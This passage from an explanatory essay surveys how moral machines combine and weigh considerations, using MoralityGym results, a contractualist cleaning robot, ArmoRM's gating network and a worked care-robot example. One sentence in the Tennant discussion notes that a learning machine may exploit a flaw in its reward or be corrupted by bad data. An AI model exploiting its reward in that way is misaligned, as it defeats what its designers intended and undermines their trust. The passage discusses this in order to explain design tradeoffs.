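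- PPO Shaped learned by the same method, but with the moral cost subtracted from its reward.
- PPO-Lagrangian and CPO tried to earn the task reward while keeping the moral cost down to a limit of zero.

Some of their average scores were as follows.

| Scenario and chain | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, Utility | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
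| Switch7, with several levers, Utility | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or switch, Dual-Process | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push with self-sacrifice, Dual-Process with agent harm | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
| Push or switch with self-sacrifice, Dual-Process with agent harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PPO Shaped came first in all 14 comparisons. Like CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, it trained on costs from the same chain that later graded it. Its high scores therefore show that it learned to avoid what the designers penalised, but not whether an agent could work out the norms for itself. PPO-Lagrangian scored low, which shows that an agent can fail even with the norms built into its training.

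PPO protected itself much better than it protected people, as expected, because its reward fell by 100 points when the agent came to harm and did not change when people died. Random beat CPO in both self-sacrifice scenarios in the table, which is harder to explain. The top norm in those scenarios forbids harming people by pushing, and an agent that moves at random may seldom push anyone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Random scored only 0.475 in a third self-sacrifice scenario under the same chain.

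### Norms that users can change

The norms in MoralityGym stay the same however people react to the agent. Sweepy, the cleaning robot, also starts with fixed norms, but its users' feedback affects what it does. *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* bases Sweepy on contractualism, here the theory that an action is appropriate if the norms governing dealings between two parties can justify it. In simulations, Sweepy learned from feedback and adapted its actions to different scenarios. The paper claims that this approach supports users' autonomy and fairness better than utilitarian or purely rule-based designs. Simulations can show that the learning works, but trials with people are needed to find out whether they would consider the robot fair.

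Suppose the robot Sweepy has a norm against vacuuming while someone is asleep, and vacuuming at night scores −6. Ana, who owns the flat, keeps telling Sweepy that she doesn't mind the noise, and the score rises to −1. Her flatmate Ben is a light sleeper and has said nothing. If Sweepy pools all its feedback, Ana has in effect given permission on Ben's behalf. A contractualist design handles this better, because the norm between Sweepy and Ana can change without changing the one between Sweepy and Ben. Sweepy would need to score vacuuming separately for each of them.

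Feedback is also hard to interpret because it doesn't always express a norm. When Ana praises the robot for cleaning the kitchen at midnight, she may be expressing a norm, a preference or just a good mood. If the robot treats all praise as evidence of a norm, it will end up treating whatever pleases its user as what it ought to do.

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places designs for moral machines on a continuum from hand-written rules to values learned entirely from behaviour or text. Rules are easy for regulators to check, but they can contradict one another and fail to cover new situations. Learned values adapt better, but the machine may exploit a flaw in its reward, or someone may corrupt what it learns with bad data. Tennant and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, as Sweepy does. A sensible combination would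 let Ana's feedback change when the robot cleans but not whether it may film her guests.

### Three uses of memory

Some designs give the agent a broader record of good and bad experiences. *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents* (Cervantes, López and Cervantes, 2020) refers to two of them, a model from 2016 and LIDA. The 2016 model treats the agent's good and bad past experiences as a separate input and merges them with its preferences, ethical rules and current emotional state into a single cue, which guides the choice between options.

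In one test case, the agent was driving and had to stop for a pedestrian or drive on. The model first evaluated each option with fuzzy rules, which can apply partly. A fuzzy rule in favour of stopping for nearby pedestrians might apply fully at five metres and only weakly at 40. The model also took into account the agent's experiences with each option, a set of fuzzy ethical rules and the agent's emotional state. It then combined these assessments to find the most appropriate option.

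The designers gave the agent its experiences instead of letting it collect them, so the case can illustrate how a memory affects a decision but can't show that the agent would form sensible memories on its own. In a second case, the designers supplied new experiences and new rules for the first evaluation but kept the same ethical rules. They treated the ethical rules as carrying over between situations and experience as tied to a particular choice. Merging everything into one cue is risky, because if another car once hit the agent from behind when it stopped, a strong enough memory of the crash could outweigh the rule about giving way.

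LIDA is a cognitive architecture, a general model of how a mind perceives, remembers and decides. Wallach, Franklin and Allen wrote about moral decisions in LIDA in 2010. According to Cervantes and colleagues, LIDA and the 2016 model both use anticipated moral emotions to regulate decisions. When an agent considers breaking a norm, it computes something like guilt before it acts. This anticipated guilt works as a punishment, and anticipated pride works as a reward.

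In a machine without feelings, this guilt is a number, and the designer has to decide how to calculate it. A number based on the strength of the norm repeats the norm score, and one based on how earlier violations turned out repeats the experience score. A model that adds up rules, experiences and emotions may therefore count one bad incident three times.

The design in Kuipers's *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016) has no separate score for experience. Following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, Kuipers proposes fast rules that respond when a situation matches a pattern such as harm, cheating or betrayal. Slower reasoning then mostly justifies the reaction and rarely changes it. What an agent reacts to changes gradually, mainly through other people's example and explanations. Over long periods, experience and deliberation are "compiled" into new fast rules. Before the robot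 has learned how to respond to a pattern, it can use the closeness of the match as a reward to learn from.

In the care robot, the sight of a person on the floor might match the pattern for harm and trigger a call for help. The patient, her daughter and the night nurse would then explain what was wrong with the call. After enough such conversations, the robot might no longer call for help when a patient on the floor is awake and talking. Experience would have changed the rule itself, so the robot would have no separate experience score to add. But it would be hard to tell how much of its reaction came from past incidents, and Kuipers presents no experiment showing that a robot would learn the right lesson from them.

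### Learned action values

Reinforcement learning has a more exact way to store experience. The agent keeps a number Q, called an action value, for each action in each kind of situation, and adjusts it after every attempt. If we ignore later effects of the action, the rule is

New Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. Suppose the value Q of calling an ambulance starts at 0 and α is 0.2. A false alarm brings a reward of −5, and a call that finds a real injury brings 10. Three false alarms take Q to −1, −1.8 and −2.44. A real injury then raises it to about 0.05. If the real injury had come first, the same four calls would have left Q at about −1.42.

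The order of results matters because each new result partly overwrites the older ones. This is useful when circumstances change, such as when a new patient moves in, but dangerous when emergencies are rare, because a long run of false alarms can almost erase the effect on Q of the one call that saved someone. A low Q can also persist because, if the robot stops calling ambulances, it gets no new results for that action and Q doesn't change.

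A single value also hides how mixed the results were, since an action that is always mediocre can have the same Q as one that alternates between very good and very bad results. *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (Plebe, 2014) describes a neural network that models parts of the brain and learns about actions in a simple simulated environment. One part represents the values of what the agent perceives, another holds negative values, and a third compares the two. A designer could similarly keep separate totals for good and bad results, which would show when an action with a middling Q has caused serious harm.

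The meaning of an action value, Q, depends entirely on the reward. Tennant and colleagues discuss rewards that express moral frameworks, so that an agent can learn from experience and still follow a stated principle. If the reward measures other people's welfare, Q estimates the action's effect on that welfare, and if the reward penalises broken norms, Q estimates how far the action will break them. The care robot's table already has columns for welfare and norms, so it is unclear what a separate column for experience would add.

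### Counting a false alarm twice

One objection to a separate experience score is that past outcomes matter only as evidence about future ones. We care that earlier ambulance calls went badly because this suggests that the next one will too. If the robot has already used its memory of those calls to predict the consequences of calling, the experience score counts the same facts twice.

The following numbers are invented. The robot compares calling an ambulance with waiting, which scores zero. If the patient is injured, calling scores 10 for its effects on others. A false alarm scores −2, because it disturbs people's sleep and occupies an ambulance. The designer assumed that half of such falls cause an injury, so calling scored 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.

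The robot now has a record of 20 earlier calls after similar falls, 15 of which were false alarms. If it uses this record to correct the designer's estimate of the chance of injury, the estimate drops to 25% and the score for calling drops to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. The designer could also turn the record into an experience score, for example by subtracting the number of false alarms from the number of justified calls, dividing by the total, and multiplying by ten: 10 × (5 − 15) / 20 = −5. The table below uses the original weights and leaves out norms and costs to the robot.

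| How the robot uses its memory | Others (weight 0.4) | Experience (weight 0.2) | Total for calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Only to predict injuries | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only as an experience score | 4 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | −5 | −0.6 |

The robot waits only in the last case, where the 15 false alarms count twice. They have already lowered the estimated chance of injury, and counting them again in the experience score adds no information about the patient but reverses the decision. The experience score is also crude because it gives one lost night's sleep as much weight as one treated injury.

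Double counting can also make the total too high. If the experience score were the average value of the earlier calls, it would be (5 × 10 − 15 × 2) / 20 = 1, the same as the corrected prediction. The total would then be 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the robot would favour calling more strongly than it should. In effect, the weight for others would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

A call can be the right decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm. On these figures, calling is better than waiting even though three out of four calls will be unnecessary. If the robot judges its past decisions by their results, it will mark down calls that were right on the evidence it had at the time.

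A designer might still want an experience score because the robot's predictions are poor. Suppose patients begin to hide their falls after a few false alarms, and the robot's simulation stops when the ambulance leaves. The record could then contain harm that the simulation misses. This is a good reason to use the record, but it is still evidence about effects on others. The robot could combine the two estimates before it applies the moral weight:

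Score for others = 0.7 × prediction + 0.3 × past average

The designer chooses the weights 0.7 and 0.3 according to how much they trust each estimate. The weights add up to one, so having two estimates of the same effect does not make it count for more. The past average should also come from records that the prediction has not used, or the same false alarms will have too much influence on the combined estimate. The weight of 0.4 for others can then stay the same.

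### Promises and shared history

The past can also matter when it doesn't change the predicted consequences. Suppose two patients fall and the robot predicts the same consequences for both, but last week it promised one of them that it would ask her before calling anyone. Many people would say that the promise gives the robot a reason in her case that it does not have in the other. Several of Ross's prima facie duties depend on the past in this way, since we can keep only promises we have made, repair only wrongs we have done and return only kindnesses we have received.

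A utilitarian could reply that breaking the promise would damage the patient's trust, so the predicted consequences aren't the same. To remove this difference, suppose the patient will have forgotten the promise by morning, nobody else knows of it, and breaking it would not affect what the robot does later. Anyone who thinks the robot still has a reason to keep the promise must accept that the past matters beyond what it helps predict, while anyone who thinks no reason is left can treat the robot's whole memory as evidence.

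Psychology offers some support for the idea that shared history creates commitments, at least in how people think. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, explains morality as the result of attempts to reach agreements that benefit each person. A contribution published alongside it explains how people can feel committed without any explicit agreement. When two people do something together, each has to adapt to what the other is expected to do, which makes the expectations obvious to both, and each then wants to avoid disappointing the other. A patient who has spent months working out a bedtime routine with a robot may feel that it owes her something, though her feeling doesn't prove that it does.

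This reply shows that a robot may need to remember more than it needs for prediction, but it does not justify an experience score based on past outcomes. A promise is not a good or bad result of an earlier call, and an average over 20 calls would not preserve it. It fits better under norms, as a rule between this robot and this patient, much like the norms between Sweepy and each of its users. Scoring the promise under both norms and experience would again count it twice.

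One incident can still properly affect two scores. Suppose the robot called an ambulance in March against the patient's wishes, the call was a false alarm, and the robot then promised to ask her first next time. The false alarm is evidence that she is less likely to be hurt after her next fall, so it changes the score for others. The promise changes the norm score. A designer can check whether both entries belong by holding the predicted consequences fixed and asking whether each memory would still change what the robot should do. The promise arguably would, but the false alarm would not.

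The distinction matters when the care service replaces the robot. The new robot could do without the record of false alarms if it had a better way to detect injuries. But if the promise was made on behalf of the service, the new robot should have a record of it, however good its predictions are.

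## How circumstances change the weights

The designer of the care robot chose its weights for a patient who was awake and said she was all right. If she has hit her head, most people would want her safety to count for more and her wish to be left alone to count for less. Philosophers disagree about how much circumstances can change the strength of a moral reason, and this affects how a designer should set the weights.

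### Reasons that change from case to case

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. The best-known argument for it is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature can count for an action in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of something that looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same look is a reason to believe that it is blue, and not even a weaker reason to believe that it is red. Reasons for action seem to vary too. Illegality usually counts against an action, but it can count in favour when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes with private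 life.

Holism is a claim about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism allows some features to count the same way in every actual case, as long as they could count differently in another.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguishes reasons from the circumstances that affect them. An intensifier strengthens a reason and an attenuator weakens it. An enabler allows a feature to be a reason, and a disabler prevents it from being one. The care robot could meet circumstances that strengthen, weaken, remove or reverse a reason.

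| Circumstance | Effect | Change in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes blood thinners | Strengthens the reason to get help | Larger score or higher weight |
| The ambulance crew already knows her medical history | Weakens the reason to keep it from them | Smaller score or lower weight |
| A blow to the head has left her too confused to decide | Removes the reason to respect her refusal | Score of zero |
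| She and the robot agreed that "don't call anyone" means an intruder is listening | Turns her refusal into a reason to call | Score with the opposite sign |

Weights handle the last two rows poorly, so the designer has to change the scores instead. A weight that can't fall below zero can't turn a reason for an action into a reason against it. A weight also applies to its whole dimension. If the patient is confused, the robot may disregard her refusal, but it still should not share her medical history with the neighbours. Her refusal and her privacy both fall under norms, so setting the weight of norms to zero would remove both.

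A scheme in which context changes how much a reason weighs, but not whether it counts for or against an action, fits Ross's view better than Dancy's. As Dancy reads Ross, a feature that counts in favour of one action counts in favour of every action that has it, though other duties may outweigh it. Dancy calls this view atomism and rejects it.

Roger Crisp replies in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. Breaking a law, for example, may be wrong because it harms people or takes unfair advantage of those who obey, and right because it helps to end an injustice. Illegality can then count for or against an action, depending on which of these deeper reasons it is connected to, while the deeper reasons keep their direction. Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Harcourt (2007),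 in *Crisp's ‘Ethics Without Reasons?’*, accepts that such constant reasons clash with Dancy's main statement of holism, and offers the particularist a better one. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity considers a middle position, on which some features vary in direction and others do not. Someone who holds this position can't appeal to holism about all reasons, and so has to explain why only some features vary.

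If Crisp is right, a designer should choose dimensions that stand for ultimate reasons, such as suffering, and let facts like illegality or a refusal affect the scores. The dimensions would then never need to change sign. But people disagree about which reasons are ultimate, for example about whether a promise matters apart from its effects.

Holism does not by itself make morality impossible to program. A designer can write exceptions into a rule, for example that an adult's refusal counts against calling unless she is too confused to decide. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, regard the argument from holism to particularism as unsound or question-begging. They also point out that if holism and particularism were both true, an enormous range of considerations could be reasons. Even the colour of the carpet could matter, because blood doesn't show on a dark red one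 and a robot that relies on its camera may need to take that into account.

### Describing the situation

A program needs a description of the circumstances before it can adjust to them. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) proposes a vocabulary for such descriptions. It is an ontology, a formal list of classes and relations from which a program can draw inferences. An applied ethicist outlined the classes, and engineers implemented them.

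One part of ApplE covers ethical theories, principles and typical moral problems. The other describes an event by its domain, time and place, and by the agents involved and their roles. An active agent acts with a certain intention, and a passive agent is affected by the action. Each action can uphold or violate principles, and its consequences have a severity, a utility and a duration. In these terms, the patient's fall is an event in a bedroom at night. The robot is the active agent, in the role of carer, and the patient is the passive agent. If the robot waits, an injury could go untreated, which would be a consequence with high severity and long duration.

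Aijaz and colleagues tried the ontology on the case of a doctor who prescribed 30 tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor meant well and wanted to spare the patient repeated visits, but did not fully know how addictive the drug was and broke a policy on doses. The patient became addicted. The program applied the following rule:

Sum = severity × utility × duration + intention + principle violated + principle upheld

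If the sum is below zero, the action is morally wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the addiction scores 3 for severity, −1 for utility and 3 for duration, which multiply to −9. If the good intention scores 1, the violated principle −2 and the upheld principle 1, the sum is −9 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −9, so the prescription was wrong. If the consequence is instead pain relief that scores 1 on all three, and the other scores stay the same, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 1.

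The printed rule applies to one consequence at a time and classes the action as wrong if any of them gives a negative sum, so the pain relief can't offset the addiction. The rule also doesn't require the agent whose intention is scored to be the one who performed the action, so in a record with two agents, one agent's action could be scored using the other's intentions.

The rule doesn't include role, time or place, and every term in it has the same fixed weight. ApplE can record that the robot is a carer and that it is night, but a designer would have to add the step that turns those facts into weights.

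Software checks found no contradictions in the ontology, and queries such as who took part in the event returned the expected answers. These tests show that ApplE can store the case consistently, but they are weak evidence that its moral verdicts are right, because the written case already included the judgment that the doctor was at fault. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that a description may leave out something that would change the decision. They expect people to use ApplE first in fields with well-established norms.

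### One row of weights for each kind of situation

The simplest way to get from a description to weights is to look them up in a table. The following weights are invented.

| Situation | Others | Actor | Norms | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall without signs of injury | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fall with a head injury | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Visitor in the room | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

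Suppose the patient has hit her head, and the robot switches to the second row of weights but keeps its original scores. The total for calling an ambulance is 0.8 × 6 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−3) = 4.8 − 0.05 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 4.1. Staying gets 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.5, and obeying gets −4.0 + 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.05 = −3.4. Calling has the highest total, so the robot calls the ambulance.

A regulator or a patient's family can read such a table and object to a row. But the table doesn't cover the case where the patient hits her head while a visitor is in the room, so the designer needs either another row or an order of priority. The number of rows can grow quickly, because ten facts that can each be true or false make 1,024 combinations.

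A table also changes the weights abruptly. A robot that is unsure whether the patient hit her head might switch back and forth between rows as its camera image changes. The designer could blend the rows instead:

Weights = (1 − p) × ordinary weights + p × head-injury weights

Here *p* is the robot's estimate of the probability that she has a head injury. Staying scores 1.6 points higher than calling with the ordinary weights, and 1.6 points lower with the head-injury weights, so the robot calls when *p* rises above 0.5. That threshold seems high for an injury that can kill, so a cautious designer would make the weights change faster than *p*.

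### Importance and temperature

The model of human choice in *Moral dimensionality* has no fixed rows, because each situation has its own list of importances. If I₁ to Iₙ are these importances and v₁(A) to vₙ(A) are the values of option A, the calculation has two steps:

L(A) = I₁ × v₁(A) + … + Iₙ × vₙ(A)

P(A) = e^(L(A)/T) / (e^(L(A)/T) + e^(L(B)/T))

The first step is a weighted sum. The second, a softmax, turns the sums for options A and B into a probability of choosing A. With more options, the denominator has one term for each. The temperature *T* sets how much a difference between the sums affects the probability. The care robot's original totals of 0.2, 1.8 and −0.3 would give the following probabilities.

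| Temperature | Call an ambulance | Stay and watch | Obey and go to recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 15% | 76% | 9% |
| 5 | 30% | 42% | 28% |

At a low temperature, the best option is almost always chosen, and at a high temperature, the choice is close to random. The temperature never changes which option is most probable. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the temperature. The overall size of the weights therefore matters here, whereas in a plain weighted sum only their ratios matter.

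Circumstances could affect a person's choice by changing either how much each moral dimension matters to them or the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Someone who panics may still know what matters most but act on it less reliably. This randomness may describe people well, but it is hard to defend in a care robot. At a temperature of 1, the robot would leave its patient alone on the floor about one night in eleven.

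The manuscript uses the model to define the moral dimensionality of an idea, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions the calculation needs across all situations. A slogan such as "abortion is morally acceptable" has few dimensions, while a story about a relative who chose an abortion in desperate circumstances has many. The manuscript suggests that people apply ideas with more dimensions more consistently, but says this still needs experimental testing. It also notes that the model is very simple. A person might, for example, stop comparing options as soon as one looks very good.

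### Deciding in a hurry

Lack of time changes people's moral judgments, but the changes may not reflect what matters morally. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) cites experiments in which adults under mental load judged people less by their intentions and more by outcomes, as young children do. Being busy doesn't make other people's intentions matter less, so a designer who copied the weights of hurried people would make the robot reproduce the effects of their haste.

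In Kanwal and colleagues' model, the breadth of moral reasoning is the number of separate parties and connections between them that an agent represents, and its depth is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. More of either takes more computation, so an agent with little time must reduce one or the other. If it represents several people as one group, it must treat them alike. A robot that represented the patient's daughter and her neighbour only as "family and friends" would have to phone both or neither.

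Simulating too little of the future can be worse. Bleeding inside the skull may cause no symptoms for hours. If the robot has to decide quickly and simulates only the next hour, it may predict that nothing bad will happen and give staying its usual score of 3. Raising the weight for others would then make staying look better, because it would multiply a mistaken score by a larger number. An emergency may call for new weights, but it also leaves less time to work out the scores they multiply.

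### Asking the user

A designer can avoid setting weights by asking people what the machine should do. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, give two reasons to prefer this. To set weights, people would have to foresee every context in which their priorities might differ. Someone who can't stand the cold, for example, might put comfort before ecology only in winter. The machine's behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so a user who adjusts them may not get what she wanted.

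Their program controls simulated buildings that store and share electricity. It has four objectives: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. It works in five steps:

1. During training, the program learns a separate action value for each objective. Five learners explore different compromises. One gives all four objectives equal weight, and each of the others gives one objective a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the rest.
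2. The program divides each action value by the value the action would have if its rewards were always as high as possible. The result, between 0 and 1, shows how well the action satisfies the objective.
3. The user sets thresholds, such as at least 60% for both ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and only 50% for well-being.
4. If some action meets the thresholds, the program acts by itself. If none does, the situation counts as a dilemma, and the user picks an action. She also defines a context by giving a lower and an upper bound for each of the 11 numbers that describe the situation.
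5. When a later dilemma falls within all of these bounds, the program repeats the action she picked.

Chaput's thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, explains that settling all dilemmas in one context the same way reduces the number of questions to the user. To keep each question short, the program leaves out any action that is no better than some other action on any of the four objectives and worse on at least one. It also leaves out near-copies of other actions. This reduced the 45 candidate actions to an average of 16 and then to an average of four.

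In a test of 10,000 time steps, the user had to define 42 contexts, most of them early on. This is a manageable number, but the user was one of the researchers, who knew what the 11 numbers meant. Chaput and colleagues say that studies with several non-experts are still needed. In another test, they tried 20 random sets of weights on the learned actions, and every set scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for the environment. A user who cared most about the environment would have had few good options, because users can only choose among actions that the program has found.

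Defining a context by bounds on observations could be dangerous for the care robot. Suppose the patient's daughter has told the robot to stay and watch whenever her mother is on the floor at night, awake, with a pulse between 60 and 100. One night her mother hits her head, but she is talking and her pulse is 80. If the robot has no measurement for head injuries, it treats this as the same context and stays without asking the daughter, who would have given a different answer.

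### A network that sets the weights

Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers as a substitute for human judgment. Most reward models give each answer a single score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. Some of these are not moral, but combining them poses the same problem as combining moral dimensions. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety matters a great deal when a request invites a harmful answer and much less when someone wants help with mathematics.

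A small neural network, the gating network, therefore sets the weights. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the total is

R = g₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉(x, y)

Each *r* is a score and each *g* is a weight. The gating network ends in a softmax, which here produces weights rather than action probabilities, so the weights are never negative and always add up to one. Because the network takes only the request as input, all answers to the same request get the same weights. If the weights also depended on the answer, a worse answer could rank above a better one.

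In an invented example with only two objectives, one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, the first answer has the higher weighted total, 0.83 to 0.45. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also corrected for overlap between dimensions. Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer, so almost any set of weights would have favored verbose answers. Before applying the weights, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. They chose the multiple so that the corrected score no longer rose or fell with verbosity in a reference set of answers.

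The gating network learned its weights from pairs of answers marked as preferred and rejected. ArmoRM did better overall on RewardBench than the single-score model that Wang and colleagues had built it on. RewardBench tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

| Part of RewardBench | ArmoRM with gating network | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
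| Hard chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Earlier test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

ArmoRM also scored close to the 89.3 of a reward model with more than 40 times as many parameters. Wang and colleagues credit both the 19 objectives and the gating network. Their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because it doesn't include the same 19 scores with fixed weights. The improvement might come mostly from the extra training data and the more detailed scores rather than from the changing weights.

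*reward-lens* (2026) later compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of Skywork, a single-score reward model of similar size. For up to 200 pairs of answers on each quality tested, it measured how far through the network's layers the difference between the answers first reached half its final size. This happened about 90% of the way through Skywork for every quality, but earlier on average in ArmoRM, where it also varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes this to weights that change with the request. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and replacing ArmoRM's gating network with fixed weights would be a more direct test.

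Researchers have also used ArmoRM's 19 scores with their own weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training a small language model on mixtures of ArmoRM objectives and then evaluating it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. The set-up imitates a common practical problem, in which a chatbot is trained with one set of weights but its users may later care about something else.

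Anyone can read the weights that the gating network assigns to a particular request, but it is much harder to find out why it assigned them, or what weights it would assign to an unfamiliar request. If a care robot used such a network, the family could see afterwards that norms had a weight of 0.1 that night, but they would have no table of weights to review and object to beforehand.

### New weights or new scores?

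In the head-injury row, the robot's weights change but its scores stay the same. But a blow to the head also changes what is likely to happen to the patient if nobody comes, so the designer could instead keep the ordinary weights and change the scores for others. Calling would still score 6, but staying would fall from 3 to −2 and obeying from −5 to −9.

| Action | Total with new weights | Total with new scores |
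|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Stay and watch | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Obey and go to recharge | −3.4 | −1.9 |

The robot calls an ambulance in both cases. It would also call one if the blow had left the patient too confused for her refusal to count. If all three norm scores depended on that refusal, they would become zero. With the ordinary weights and the original scores for others, the totals would then be 1.7 for calling, 1.2 for staying and −1.5 for obeying. Someone who sees only that the robot called an ambulance can't tell which of these changes its designer made.

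Watching many such nights might not help either if the robot chose by softmax. At a temperature of 1, it would call 83% of the time with the new weights and 56% with the new scores. But with the new scores and a temperature of 0.25, it would also call 83% of the time and stay about 17%, the same as with the new weights at a temperature of 1. An observer who didn't know the temperature could hardly tell new weights from new scores.

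A choice unrelated to the injury shows more clearly how changing the weights differs from changing the scores. While the ambulance crew treats the patient, a visitor asks the robot to fetch his glasses from the room of a lodger who has told it to keep out. Fetching them scores 1 for others and −2 for norms, and refusing scores zero. With the ordinary weights, the total for fetching them is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the robot refuses. With the head-injury weights, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot enters the lodger's room, even though the injury has no bearing on the visitor's request. The new weights were meant to express the urgency of the injury, but they apply to every effect on anybody and to every norm. The new scores affect only the actions whose consequences the injury changes.

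The two methods can also disagree when the robot is unsure. When it blended the rows of weights, it called once the probability of a head injury, *p*, rose above 0.5. If it keeps the ordinary weights and averages the scores instead, staying scores 3 − 5*p* for others and 1.8 − 2*p* in total. Calling has a total of 0.2, so the robot calls only when *p* is above 0.8. The thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but in this example only the robot that blends weights would call when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8.

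If the designer had doubled every score for others, the methods would always lead to the same choice, because doubling those scores has exactly the same effect as doubling the weight. Here they can lead to different choices because the injury lowers the scores for staying and leaving but doesn't change the score for calling.

For a head injury, changing the scores is usually the better method. A doctor can say whether −2 is a reasonable estimate of what happens to such patients when they wait, but no medical evidence shows that other people's welfare should count for 0.8. New weights make more sense when the predicted consequences stay the same but the priorities change. For example, the patient might decide that she now cares more about safety than privacy.

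A designer who makes both changes risks counting the possible head injury twice. If the robot estimates a 40% chance of a head injury, either blended weights or averaged scores alone would make it stay. With both, calling scores about 1.8 and staying about 1.0, so the robot calls.

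## When weights differ between actions, a worse action can come out ahead

In every example so far, the robot has applied the same weights to all the actions it compared. This guarantees something that most people would take for granted: if one action dominates another, meaning that it scores higher on every dimension, it also gets the higher total. The proof takes one line. For actions *a* and *b* with shared weights,

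V(a) − V(b) = w₁ × (s₁(a) − s₁(b)) + … + wₙ × (sₙ(a) − sₙ(b))

If *a* dominates *b*, every bracket is positive, so the sum is also positive whenever the weights are. The size of the positive weights doesn't matter, so the designer can let an emergency change them by any amount that keeps them positive.

The proof works only because w₁ is the same for both actions and can be factored out. A designer may have a reason to use different weights for different actions. Suppose a care robot can predict the effects of staying with its patient fairly well, but not the effects of calling an ambulance. It seems sensible to rely less on the prediction for calling, and the obvious way is to lower the weight of predicted effects for that action alone.

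### Weights that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose weights of this kind. They combine scores from moral theories, not dimensions. Each theory gives every action a score, and the theory's weight is its credence, which here stands for the share of people who endorse it. The credences add up to one, and the robot chooses by weighted sum. Researchers usually get such credences by asking people about simplified dilemmas, so Szabo and Modgil want the robot to adjust them to the situation it is actually in. They suggest four factors that could matter:

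- Limited resources. Szabo and Modgil assume that a robot can apply a rule quickly, though they note that others dispute this. Predicting consequences takes much more computation, because there are many possible actions, uncertain effects and other agents to consider.
- Uncertainty about distant consequences. In a trolley problem, the five people on the track might be escaped murderers, and the one on the other track a scientist close to a medical discovery. The less anyone knows about such things, the less credence a theory based on consequences should get.
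- Novelty. Whoever banned vehicles from a park probably didn't think of an ambulance coming for an injured person. Theories based on rules should lose credence in situations that the rules did not anticipate.
- Supererogation. A costly sacrifice may stop being a duty when the real situation offers a cheaper option that the survey left out.

Each factor becomes a number for every pair of action and theory. The number is above 0 and at most 1, and a low number means that the theory's score for that action deserves little trust. Szabo and Modgil give two ways to apply the factors:

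Product: new weight = α × credence × factor₁ × … × factorₘ

Minimum: new weight = α × the smallest of credence, factor₁, …, factorₘ

The constant α rescales the results so that the weights for each action add up to one.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin, without which many diabetics may die if the blockade lasts. The right room holds an unconscious patient, who will die if the robot goes left. The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, which here is a single rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger.

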